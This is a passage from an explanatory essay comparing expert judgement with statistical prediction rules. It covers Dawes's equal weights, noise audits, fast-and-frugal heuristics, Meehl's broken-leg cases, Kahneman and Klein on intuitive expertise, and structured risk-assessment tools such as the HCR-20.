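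In Libby's 1976 study of bankruptcy prediction, most loan officers did better than statistical models of their own judgements, but Goldberg reversed this result by rescaling the data. Libby gave 43 officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Libby suggested that bootstrapping, which replaces experts with models of their judgements, might fail when the experts are highly skilled and the criterion is reliable. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very skewed distributions, with a few extreme values that had too much influence on a weighted sum. After he rescaled the ratios to remove the skew, 72% of the models beat their officers.

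Goldberg chose the rescaling after seeing Libby's result, so it is weaker evidence than a fresh study would be. But it is a standard correction, and it shows that, in practice, the model has to represent the cues in roughly the way the expert uses them. Either way, bankers have little reason to model their loan officers because, as Dawes points out, the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

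Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 52 tasks, leaving out studies that gave the judges feedback. The models beat the judges in 42 of the tasks, and their correlation with the criterion was 0.07 higher on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). Models of weather forecasters were exactly as accurate as the forecasters, and clinicians who estimated IQ from summaries of inkblot tests did better than their models.

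The lens equation suggests why experts gain less. Karelaia and Hogarth report an average C of 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. With the other averages for each group, the equation implies that perfect consistency would add about 0.13 for novices and 0.02 for experts, which is close to what Kaufmann and Wittmann found. The two reviews share some studies, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The result still suggests that experts often know something that a linear model of them omits, and that this knowledge improves their accuracy about as much as their inconsistency reduces it.

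A model of an expert's judgement also preserves the expert's mistakes. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, models of Einhorn's three pathologists would have predicted survival no better than the pathologists did. The pathologists weighted the evidence wrongly, and the models would have applied the same wrong weights, only more consistently.

### Random and equal weights

Researchers first explained bootstrapping by saying that the model captures an expert's sound policy and removes his lapses. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan saw in 1974 that this explanation needed another test. If the expert's policy matters, his weights should do better than weights chosen at random. They generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five studies, fixing in advance only whether each cue counted for or against the outcome. Dawes gives the resulting correlations with the criterion:

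| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Cross-validated regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
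| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The first three columns are averages over judges, models or sets of weights. The judges' figure for faculty ratings comes from an admissions committee and is based on only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale.

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and clearly better in two of the studies. Equal weights beat those models in all five. So the judges' weights contributed little beyond the direction of each cue. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill lies in choosing the right variables, and that after this one only has to "know how to add".

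The ellipses are a useful check because the experimenters knew the true formula, and it was not a plain sum of the features. They multiplied each pair of an ellipse's three features (size, eccentricity and greyness) and added the three products. A plain sum still correlated 0.97 with the result, because increasing any feature raised the value whatever the other two were. Dawes calls such cues conditionally monotone. A sum would do badly if increasing a cue raised the value in some cases and lowered it in others, or if middling values were best.

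### Why the exact weights matter so little

Take two cues that are unrelated to each other and correlate 0.5 and 0.3 with the criterion. Standardise them, which means expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. The best weights are then 0.5 and 0.3, and other weights do as follows:

| Weights | Correlation with the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 (the best) | 0.58 |
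| Equal | 0.57 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 (the wrong way round) | 0.51 |
| Equal, with the weaker cue counted backwards | 0.14 |

Psychologists call this a flat maximum because accuracy barely changes near the best weights, so there is little to gain from finding them exactly. The maximum is even flatter when the cues overlap. If one formula gives the first of two cues twice the weight of the second, and another formula does the reverse, their scores correlate 0.80 when the cues are unrelated and 0.93 when the cues correlate 0.5.

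The last row of the table shows how much depends on the signs. Someone, usually the expert, has to know that earlier convictions raise the risk and that having a job lined up lowers it.

Standardising matters when cues come in different units. Dawes compares an applicant who scored 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and has a college grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades hardly count. If the standard deviations among applicants are 100 points for the GRE and 0.3 for grades, the first applicant is ahead by 0.7 standard deviations on the test and behind by 1.3 on grades, so an equally weighted sum of the standardised scores ranks the second applicant higher.

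Dawes proposed predicting marital happiness by subtracting a couple's rate of fighting from their rate of lovemaking, without standardising either. His colleague John Howard already had suitable records from 42 couples. Only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, whereas all 12 unhappy couples did. In a further group of 27 people at Oregon, the difference correlated 0.40 with ratings of happiness, though neither rate alone was a statistically significant predictor.

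Equal weights can also be used when there is no measured outcome from which to estimate weights. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, but opponents objected that the proposed one caused worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the candidates on each aim. The policymakers could not agree on the relative importance of stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The bullet with the best overall score stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. All but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight.

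### When fitted weights are better

With enough cases, regression finds the best weights, so fitted weights should eventually predict new cases better than equal weights do. Dawes says this may take as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue. The example with two cues shows why such a threshold exists.

A rule that gives both cues a weight of 0.4 is wrong by 0.1 on each. This adds 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, to its mean squared error, however many cases the researcher has. Regression weights are right on average but vary by chance from sample to sample, which adds about 1.32/n to the error with n cases. This added error is 0.066 with 20 cases and 0.007 with 200, and it falls to 0.02 at 66 cases, or 33 per cue. If the cues had correlated 0.6 and 0.2 with the criterion, equal weights would have been further off, and regression would have become more accurate than them at about 15 cases. The threshold therefore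 depends on how unequal the best weights are, and Dawes's ratio is only a rough guide.

Grove and Meehl reported that weighted regression did better than unweighted sums, which seems to contradict Dawes and Corrigan. Sample size may explain much of the disagreement. The study of neurosis and psychosis had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per cue, and regression beat equal weights by 0.46 to 0.34. The study of grades had only nine students per cue, and equal weights beat regression by 0.60 to 0.57. An institution with thousands of records should therefore fit its weights, but a small department choosing among a few dozen applicants a year will probably do better with equal weights.

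### Consistency and noise

Inaccurate weights make predictions only slightly worse, so inconsistent weights must make them much worse if they are to explain why experts do badly. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) tested this on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with weighted sums of the seven. In one simulation they used the same random positive weights for every candidate, and in another they drew new weights for each candidate. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The table gives each method's correlation with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

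| Sample | Experts | Equal weights | Random weights, same for everyone | Random weights, new for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Company B, first sample | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Company B, second sample | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Changing the weights from candidate to candidate halved the accuracy. At company B, the experts did about as well as the changing weights, and all 10,000 of the consistent sets, which used the same weights for every candidate, beat them. At company A, the experts came close to the consistent sets, although 77% of those sets beat them. The experts may have had more information than the formulas, such as test profiles and what they learned by talking to the candidates.

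These results do not show that each psychologist was erratic. Each sample involved between 23 and 30 psychologists, most of whom had rated too few candidates for Yu and Kuncel to assess each psychologist separately. Some may have been consistent but stricter than their colleagues. Both inconsistency and differences in strictness cause problems for an employer who compares candidates rated by different assessors.

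Noise is the general name for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare it with bias by imagining teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but off target, while a noisy team's shots scatter. In squared terms the two errors simply add up:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Kahneman called this equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it makes noise as serious a problem as bias. Reducing noise lowers total error by the same amount whatever the bias is.

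To measure noise, an organisation can run what Kahneman and his co-authors call a noise audit. Several people judge the same cases independently, and the organisation calculates how much their answers differ. It does not need to know the right answers. Suppose three board members estimate the risk that each of three prisoners will violate parole:

| | Prisoner A | Prisoner B | Prisoner C | Member's average |
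|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 30% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Second member | 20% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Third member | 40% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Average | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

The variance of the estimates around each prisoner's average is 67 for A, 67 for B and 267 for C. The mean of these is 133, so the noise is its square root, about 11.5 percentage points. As *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) explains in applying the idea to radiation oncology, this system noise has two components:

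system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

Level noise is the difference between the members' averages. The third member is harsher than the first by 20 points, and the variance of the three averages is 67. Pattern noise is the variation left after accounting for each member's general harshness and each prisoner's average. The first member, for example, is harsher on A and milder on C than his own average would suggest. The variance from pattern noise is also 67. Some pattern noise is stable, because people respond differently to the same features of a case. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue. The board would have to present the same cases again later to separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise.

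If prisoners like these actually violate parole at rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, the board also has a bias of 10 points. Its mean squared error is 233, of which 100 comes from bias and 133 from noise.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book, *Noise*, gives examples of experts disagreeing about the same case. When underwriters at an insurance company priced the same customers independently, their premiums typically differed by 55%, about five times what most of them and their managers expected. When 208 criminal judges considered the same 16 invented cases, they agreed unanimously on whether to imprison the offender in only three. For one offence, the average recommendation was 1.1 years in prison, but one judge recommended 15.

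The lens model and the noise audit detect different parts of the variation in judgements. Adding ten points to every risk estimate doesn't change a judge's correlation with outcomes, so the lens model misses level noise when it examines one judge at a time. Occasion noise lowers a judge's Rs. A judge with stable but peculiar weights can have a perfect Rs, but those weights lower his G. Using a single rule in place of all the judges removes all of this variation, whereas modelling each judge separately would not. A single rule does not remove bias, however, and a badly chosen one makes the same mistake in every case.

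### Simple heuristics

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer draws a different lesson from the success of simple formulas. If weights matter so little, perhaps people can predict well in their heads by using very few cues. With Daniel Goldstein, he proposed a procedure called take-the-best in 1996. It chooses which of two options has the higher value on some criterion, such as which of two prisoners is likelier to violate parole:

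1. Rank the cues by validity, the share of pairs in which a cue points to the right option, counting only pairs that differ on that cue.
2. Compare the two options on the highest-ranked cue.
3. If they differ, choose the option that the cue favours and ignore the other cues.
4. If they do not differ, go to the next cue. If no cue separates them, guess.

Suppose the cues, in order, are an earlier parole violation, being under 25, and having no job waiting. If two prisoners have both violated parole before but only one is under 25, take-the-best predicts that the younger one is more likely to violate it again, without using the job cue. A weighted sum of these yes-or-no cues with weights of 4, 2 and 1 would always give the same prediction, because each weight is larger than the sum of those below it.

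A fast-and-frugal tree sorts single cases in a similar way. It is a series of questions, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. Lee Green and David Mehr designed a well-known example for patients with suspected heart attacks. If a particular segment of the electrocardiogram has changed, the patient goes to the coronary care unit. If not, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main complaint. If it is not, the patient gets an ordinary bed. If it is, the patient goes to coronary care if any one of a few other warning signs is present and otherwise gets an ordinary bed. The order of the questions and the decisions their answers lead to determine which mistakes the tree tends to make. Sending patients to coronary care at the first question means fewer missed heart attacks and more false alarms.

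In a 1999 chapter called *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, Gigerenzer, Goldstein and Jean Czerlinski compared take-the-best with regression on 20 data sets. On the cases used for fitting, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, although take-the-best used only 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression.

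In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explain such results by the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the systematic error a method makes because its form is too simple, and variance is the error that arises because its fitted values change from one sample to the next. The choice between equal and fitted weights involves the same trade-off. Take-the-best ranks each cue separately, without estimating how the cues overlap, so its variance is lower when the sample is small. It predicts better than a more complex method when the lower variance removes more error than its simplicity adds.

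Critics replied that ordinary regression was a weak benchmark. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with neural networks and other learning methods, and found that it performed well but not noticeably better. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love used regularised models, which fit weights to the data but pull them towards simpler values. These models are the same as ordinary regression when there is no pull, and make the same choices as take-the-best or equal weighting when the pull is unlimited. In all the simulations, a model between these extremes predicted best.

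The example with two cues shows how averaging equal and fitted weights can give more accurate predictions than using either set alone. At 66 cases, each set adds 0.02 to the mean squared error. Averaging halves the steady error from the equal weights and the chance error from the fitted weights. Because errors are squared, each then adds a quarter of 0.02, for a total of 0.01.

Ignoring information is rarely the best policy for anyone with a computer and a set of past cases, because the computer can give doubtful information a small weight. Gigerenzer's argument for ignoring information is stronger when people have to decide quickly, remember the procedure or explain it to others, but they still need to know which cue to consult first. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people did worst in tasks where each cue outweighed all the lesser ones together, the kind that suits take-the-best. Average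 achievement in those tasks was 0.51, compared with 0.66 when the cues deserved equal weight. They concluded that relying correctly on one or a few cues takes some expertise.

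## The case for expert judgement

Defenders of expert judgement can accept that formulas outperformed experts in most of the comparisons. They argue that experts sometimes know things about a person or a situation that no dataset includes, and that this knowledge had little chance to affect the results of the comparisons.

### Knowing the causes in one case

Gordon Allport objected to applying group rates to individuals. In the 1942 passage that Recht quotes, he wrote that a delinquent's chances depend on the pattern of his own life, and that anyone who knew all the causes at work in it could predict his future perfectly, barring accidents. He concluded that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial". If eight of ten boys from broken homes will offend again, the 80% rate is the same for all ten. Someone who found out that one boy stole to impress a brother who has since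 moved away, and that another steals whenever he drinks, might be able to tell which two will not offend again.

Psychologists call the study of a particular case idiographic and the search for general laws nomothetic, terms that Allport took from the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband. Grove and Meehl reply that idiographic work also relies on general knowledge. A historian explaining how the First World War broke out assumes that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. Similarly, the prediction that the first boy will stop stealing relies on a generalisation about boys and their older brothers, which may be wrong.

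Allport is right that knowing the causes would be better than knowing a rate. But his argument helps clinicians only if they find the causes, and an interview may leave them with a convincing but wrong explanation instead. Sarbin's counsellors interviewed every student and still predicted grades no better than an equation that used only two numbers.

### Holt's replies to Meehl

Robert Holt, an American psychologist who worked in the psychoanalytic tradition, answered Meehl in 1958 and 1970. He complained that many of the studies had tested clinicians on tasks outside their usual work. Counsellors, for example, help students with their difficulties, and forecasting first-year grades is at most a small part of that work. Holt thought good prediction starts with studying the criterion, which here means finding out what earns good grades and how to measure it. The statisticians had done some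 of this when they chose and tested their cues, while the clinicians often had to guess without it. Holt therefore distinguished naive clinical prediction, made from whatever material is at hand, from a sophisticated kind in which clinicians study the criterion and try out their methods before combining the results in their heads. He thought only the sophisticated kind gave clinicians a fair test.

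In a 1954 passage that Pollock reproduces, Meehl similarly saw no reason to treat the guesses of "an otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician" as a fair sample of clinical judgement. Melton's 14 counsellors were still graduate students.

*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook entry, suggests another way a study can be unnatural. Researchers may build a model from the features that experts say they look at. If the experts do not know what guides them, the model will leave out things that matter. The entry recommends comparing a model with clinicians' normal judgements on a representative sample of actual cases.

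These objections fit the studies of grades better than the studies by Burgess and Wittman. Wittman's psychiatrists made their forecasts at a hospital conference about their own patients, a natural setting for such judgements. Grove and Meehl also found that clinicians' experience and training made little difference to how well they did against the rules in the 136 studies. Holt's distinction doesn't settle Meehl's question, because once clinicians have studied the criterion and recorded good measures, a formula can combine those measures too.

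Holt also argued that understanding a person involves more than predicting one outcome. A therapist may want to know why a patient keeps quarrelling with his employers, and what to ask him next. Knowing that the patient has a 40% chance of losing his next job answers neither question. Meehl agreed that clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Understanding is harder to check than a forecast, though, and two therapists can give persuasive but incompatible accounts of the same patient. Holt's argument shows that clinicians do work that a formula cannot, but it gives no reason to prefer their forecasts of outcomes such as job loss.

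### Broken-leg cases

In Meehl's most famous concession to expert judgement, a sociologist has an equation that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to a film on Friday night, but she then learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. She should obviously ignore the equation. A broken-leg case is one with a rare, decisive fact that the rule leaves out, usually because it is so uncommon.

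Facts this rare can still matter because there are many kinds of them. If 50 such facts each occurred independently in one case out of 200, about 22% of cases would have at least one. Grove and Meehl accept that such cases could add up to a sizable group, and they consider research on these cases among the most important work clinical psychologists could do.

The hip cast is convincing because anyone can see that the professor is wearing it, and everyone knows that it will keep him at home. By contrast, a parole board member who senses that a prisoner has had a change of heart may be wrong about it, and even a prisoner who sincerely means to reform may violate parole.

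In his 1957 article "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?", Meehl argued that we will mostly have to use our heads, because most decisions have no formula. When there is a formula and we disagree with it, he thought we should very seldom overrule it unless the reason is as clear as a broken leg would be when predicting whether someone will go to the cinema.

Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians overrule formulas too often, since a formula with the better overall record must also be right more often when the two disagree. But they note that clinicians could still be right to overrule the formula in a smaller number of cases, hidden among the many disagreements that arise only because clinicians weight the same facts badly or inconsistently.

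In the dental school example, the equation was right about 70 of 100 applicants and the committee about 64, with the committee right in 7 of their 20 disagreements. Suppose the committee had found a real broken leg in 4 of those 20 and was right each time. It was right in only 3 of the other 16. A school that followed the equation except in those four cases would be right about 74 applicants, more than with either method alone. If the committee instead stopped making broken-leg exceptions and changed nothing else, it would be right about only 60.

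An expert with a poor overall record may therefore still be worth listening to about exceptions. Testing this requires examining the exceptions separately, as later research on actual overrides has tried to do.

### Causal theories and complex patterns

In a 1989 review, Dawes, Faust and Meehl mentioned two other ways in which experts might beat a statistical rule. One is to predict from a well-supported causal theory. An engineer can work out how much weight a bridge of a new design will bear, even though no data on such bridges exist. The expert must know the main causes, be able to measure them accurately, and have a tested theory that connects them to the outcome. Engineers often meet all three conditions, but a psychologist predicting whether a man will violate parole usually cannot meet any of them well.

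A strong theory is a reason to distrust a table of past frequencies, but it often supports calculation rather than unaided judgement. An engineer, for example, estimates a bridge's strength by putting measurements into equations rather than by judging it from the drawings. That is a mechanical rule, even though it is not an actuarial one.

Experts may also recognise complex patterns among cues. People can recognise a friend's face or hear tension in a familiar voice without being able to state a rule for doing so. In 1954 Meehl thought that clinicians could isolate patterns in a way that the statistical techniques of the time could not.

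Experts' advantage in recognising patterns has turned out to be small in studies of prediction. Some formulas let the meaning of one cue depend on another, as a clinician looking for patterns would. Grove and Meehl found that, excluding one unusually large study, these formulas' lead over clinicians was only about two percentage points larger than that of simpler formulas. Computers have also become much better at recognising patterns. Recht points out that in 1986 Meehl described machines as barely able to read printed characters, whereas large language models can now process detailed health records. An expert's remaining advantage is greatest when she notices something that nobody has recorded.

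### Firefighters and nurses

The American psychologist Gary Klein looked at experts who seemed to do their jobs well and tried to find out how they did it. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews, who often have to act before they can list and compare their options. The researchers expected each commander to consider just two options, but most came up with only one, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009).

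Klein calls the fire commanders' method recognition-primed decision making. A commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind, and a plan comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in the building in front of him, and gives the order if he expects it to work. If he sees a problem, he changes the plan, or tries the next most plausible one if the problem cannot easily be fixed. Chess masters do something similar. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which lets them find a good move without calculating every possibility.

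Nurses in intensive care units for newborns provide a closer comparison with medical prediction. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but who could not at first explain how. The researchers went through particular incidents with them in detail and identified a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and created a course to teach the cues to new nurses.

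A study that gave those nurses only the published signs of infection would have missed much of what they knew. This is good evidence that experts may not be able to list the cues they use.

Klein's studies did not compare experts with formulas, however. Researchers in his tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, so a fire captain counts as an expert if others say that a fire would have spread less under his command. Kahneman and Klein accept that someone can be much better than a novice and still be worse than a simple formula. This hardly matters for the fire captain, because nobody has a formula that can assess a burning building and decide what the crew should do, but it matters more for the nurses. Once the researchers had written down the cues, a hospital could have turned them into a score, and we cannot tell from Klein's approach whether the nurses would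 have predicted better than that score.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman, by contrast, came to the subject after seeing his own judgement fail. In 1955 he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, partly by interview. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could foresee how well he would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but his feeling of understanding each candidate remained just as strong. He called this the illusion of validity.

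He and Klein spent several years looking for their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They start from Simon's view that intuition is recognition: something in the situation acts as a cue, and the cue brings back information stored in memory. For this to produce good judgements, two conditions must hold:

- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning cues with a stable relation to what happens next.
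- The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

The first condition does not require certainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but their decisions still improve with practice. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under identifiable conditions.

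The nurse meets both conditions. A baby who is developing an infection probably shows early signs of it, and a nurse sees many babies and soon learns which of them were ill. A trader who picks stocks also gets plenty of practice, but has no reliable signs to learn from, because if public information showed that a share was too cheap, other traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Some traders will succeed by luck and become confident in a skill they do not have.

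Burgess's table shows that facts in a prisoner's file predict parole violation, though far from perfectly. But a parole board may wait months or years to learn that a man has violated parole, and it never learns how the men it refused would have behaved. Kahneman and Klein say that people do much worse than algorithms when cues are weak, because a statistical analysis can detect such cues and a formula will use them consistently.

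A 1992 review by James Shanteau fits this account fairly well. He found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, court judges, admissions officers and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results are normal. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and bad at spotting fraud, so whether to trust her depends on the task as well as the profession.

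People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Early in the twentieth century, a physician often felt that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands, and many of them became ill. He got plenty of feedback, but he was causing the illnesses he predicted. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence like his is generally a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

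Intuition can be skilled under these two conditions and may still do worse than a rule, because a regular environment with quick feedback also provides the data for a good rule. Kahneman and Klein also expect algorithms to do better than people in very predictable environments, because people's attention occasionally lapses. The case for experts is strongest where the cues are good but a rule is hard to build. A rule needs a reliable list of cues, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and reasonably stable conditions, and it has to be worth building. A commander at an unusual fire can act without most of these.

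### Does scoring by averages settle the contest?

Recht accepts that statistical rules win the comparisons but calls the contest "a rigged game". He shows that when predictions are scored by their average, the best method for a given set of data is a rule based on past rates. Meehl's restrictions also exclude problems that have no short list of possible answers, such as how to operate on a patient with a condition that nobody has treated before. Recht adds that people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average, that doctors and judges often consider benefits the score leaves out, and that relying on rules can erode expertise.

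The charge of rigging seems too strong for the yes-or-no predictions that researchers compared. Recht's derivation does not cover people who know more about the case than the rule does, and their extra knowledge would raise their average accuracy. In the dental school example, four good exceptions raised the number of correct predictions from 70 to 74. If clinicians had often noticed decisive facts that the rules missed, without making as many other mistakes, they would have beaten the rules in more of the studies.

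Recht's argument is stronger for open-ended problems. We learn very little about how to plan a difficult operation from a rule's success at predicting parole violations. In his 2026 book *The Irrational Decision*, Recht proposes tests for when a formal method is suitable. Kun (2026) summarises them in *irrational decision book review*: the goal must be unambiguous, measurable and stable, the relevant people must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough, and the problem must be expressible as optimisation. Other problems call for moral values and forms of expertise that nobody has yet analysed mathematically.

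Kun largely agrees but complains that Recht never explains what these other ways of knowing are. He thinks Recht's blog posts on the discovery of vitamins, which predated modern statistical trials, would have been a better example than the book's discussion of board games. Klein's firefighters and nurses provide part of the missing explanation, since their skill depends on recognition that they cannot fully put into words. But a fuller explanation matters, because without some account of how such expertise works, anyone could claim to have it.

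When clinicians claimed that a case was an exception to the statistical rule, Meehl's answer was to tally how often they were right. The clinician does not have to explain his reasoning, but he has to record that he thinks the case is an exception, and what he expects to happen, before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise he is likely to remember his successes and forget his failures.

This is a good answer to claims about broken legs or the causes of one person's behaviour, but collecting the evidence can take a long time. A clinician who overrules a formula's yes-or-no predictions has to be right more than half the time to justify doing so. If he overrules it ten times a year and is right in 60% of cases, his record after two years will still be hard to distinguish from guessing. He would need about 100 cases, or ten years, before 60% was two standard errors above 50%. Pooling several clinicians'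 exceptions would be quicker, but would not show which clinicians to trust.

Counting correct predictions also requires knowing the outcomes. If a parole board refuses to release a man whom the statistical table rates as safe, it cannot find out whether he would have kept the conditions of his parole. And when a therapist chooses what to ask next, or a fire commander picks one of countless possible plans, there may be no definite prediction to check. One can still compare the results that different therapists or commanders get, provided that their cases are similar. Firefighters already judge their captains in roughly this way.

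## The case for structured judgement

Many forensic psychologists and psychiatrists use a compromise between expert judgement and statistical rules called structured professional judgement, which dates from the 1990s. An assessment tool sets out which facts about a person to look for and how to rate them, but a professional makes the final judgement. A psychiatrist deciding whether a patient can safely leave a secure hospital is less likely to overlook his drug use if she has to rate it, and she can still act on a decisive fact that the tool omits. *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* cites a survey in which 90% of medium secure units in the UK reported using such tools.

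### From unaided judgement to a score alone

Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, divide an assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, rating each one, combining the ratings, and producing a final estimate of risk. They then order five methods by how many of these steps follow fixed rules.

| Method | Steps that follow rules | What the professional still decides |
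|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | None | Everything |
| Checklist | Choosing factors | How to rate and combine them, and the final estimate |
| Structured professional judgement | Choosing and rating | How to combine the ratings, and the final estimate |
| Score with permitted adjustment | Choosing, rating and combining | Whether to change the estimate |
| Score alone | All four | Nothing beyond applying the rating rules |

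Psychiatric textbooks print checklists of factors, such as age and past violence, as memory aids. Two psychiatrists with the same list can still disagree about what counts as past violence and how much it matters.

The Classification of Violence Risk, which Monahan helped to develop and partly owns, is a score that professionals may adjust. It sorts people with a tree of questions, but its developers advise a professional to review the result in case there is a "broken leg", a rare but important fact that the score leaves out. Skeem and Monahan warn that clinicians may see broken legs too often. The developers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, the scale that Bishop and Trout would use even in India, allow no adjustment. They call for "the replacement of existing practice with actuarial methods". But *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out that rating some of the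 guide's items takes clinical judgement.

### Putting the expert's rating into the formula

In all these methods, a professional who has any say over the final estimate has the last word. Sawyer's 1966 review described another possibility, in which the expert judges first and a formula has the last word. He classified methods by the kind of information they use and by who or what combines it:

| Information | Combined by a person | Combined by a formula |
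|---|---|---|
| A professional's observations | Pure clinical | Trait ratings |
| Tests and recorded facts | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |
| Both | Clinical composite | Mechanical composite |
| Either or both, plus a prediction made by the other method | Clinical synthesis | Mechanical synthesis |

In clinical synthesis, a person sees a formula's prediction and can revise it. In mechanical synthesis, a person makes a prediction and a formula combines it with the other data.

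Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, argue against clinical synthesis, in which clinicians revise a model's predictions, because clinicians who did this performed worse than the model in the few settings studied. They recommend adding anything clinicians consider important to the formula, even an overall impression or how much an interviewer liked someone, and using the data to test whether it helps.

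Suppose a score correlates 0.4 with parole violation and a board member's rating correlates 0.2. If the score and the rating are uncorrelated, the best weighted sum of the two correlates 0.45 with violation. If they correlate 0.5 with each other, the best weight for the rating is zero, because the score already contains all the useful information in the rating. A regression on past cases will find the weight, so the board member doesn't have to know which case applies.

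Adding the expert's rating to the formula is attractive for an institution with plenty of past cases, but it handles rare, decisive facts badly. If her rating usually adds little, the formula will give it a small weight, even in the one case where she has seen a hip cast on someone the formula expects to go out. Structured professional judgement lets the expert give a single fact more weight than all the others.

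### The HCR-20

The most widely studied tool of this kind is the HCR-20, which Christopher Webster and colleagues first published in 1995 and revised in 1997. Guy (2008), in *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, describes how it works. The assessor considers 20 risk factors for violence:

- Ten historical factors, such as previous violence, past substance use problems and psychopathy, which mostly cannot change.
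- Five clinical factors about the person's present state, such as negative attitudes and active symptoms of major mental illness.
- Five risk management factors about the future, such as unrealistic plans and a likely refusal of treatment.

The assessor rates each factor 0 if the evidence is against it, 1 if it may be present, and 2 if it is present. She then judges the overall risk of violence as low, moderate or high, considering the ratings, how much each factor matters for this person, and how much intervention it would take to prevent violence. She does not have to base the category on a total score.

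Two invented patients show why the developers reject a cut-off. One has a long history of violence and drug use, but he is now well, takes his medication and has a place in supervised housing. His ratings add up to 20 out of 40. The other has never been violent and scores only 6, but he has become convinced that his brother is poisoning him and says he will kill his brother first. With a cut-off of 15, only the first patient would count as dangerous. Webster and colleagues write that "it makes little sense to sum the number of risk factors present", because one factor can be enough to make someone high risk.

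They are right about the second patient, but he is close to a broken-leg case. Most patients have an ordinary mixture of factors, and for them, letting assessors change the weights from patient to patient could do harm. In Yu and Kuncel's simulations, changing the weights from one job candidate to the next halved the predictions' accuracy. Only evidence can settle whether the HCR-20's final judgements gain more from the unusual cases than they lose in the ordinary ones.

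The current third version keeps the 20 items, the three groups and the low, moderate or high rating, and still has no cut-off, according to *The Factor Structure and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist‐Short Version*. Assessors now also judge how relevant each factor is to the person and write a formulation, an account of why he might become violent and in what circumstances.

### Comparisons between types of tool

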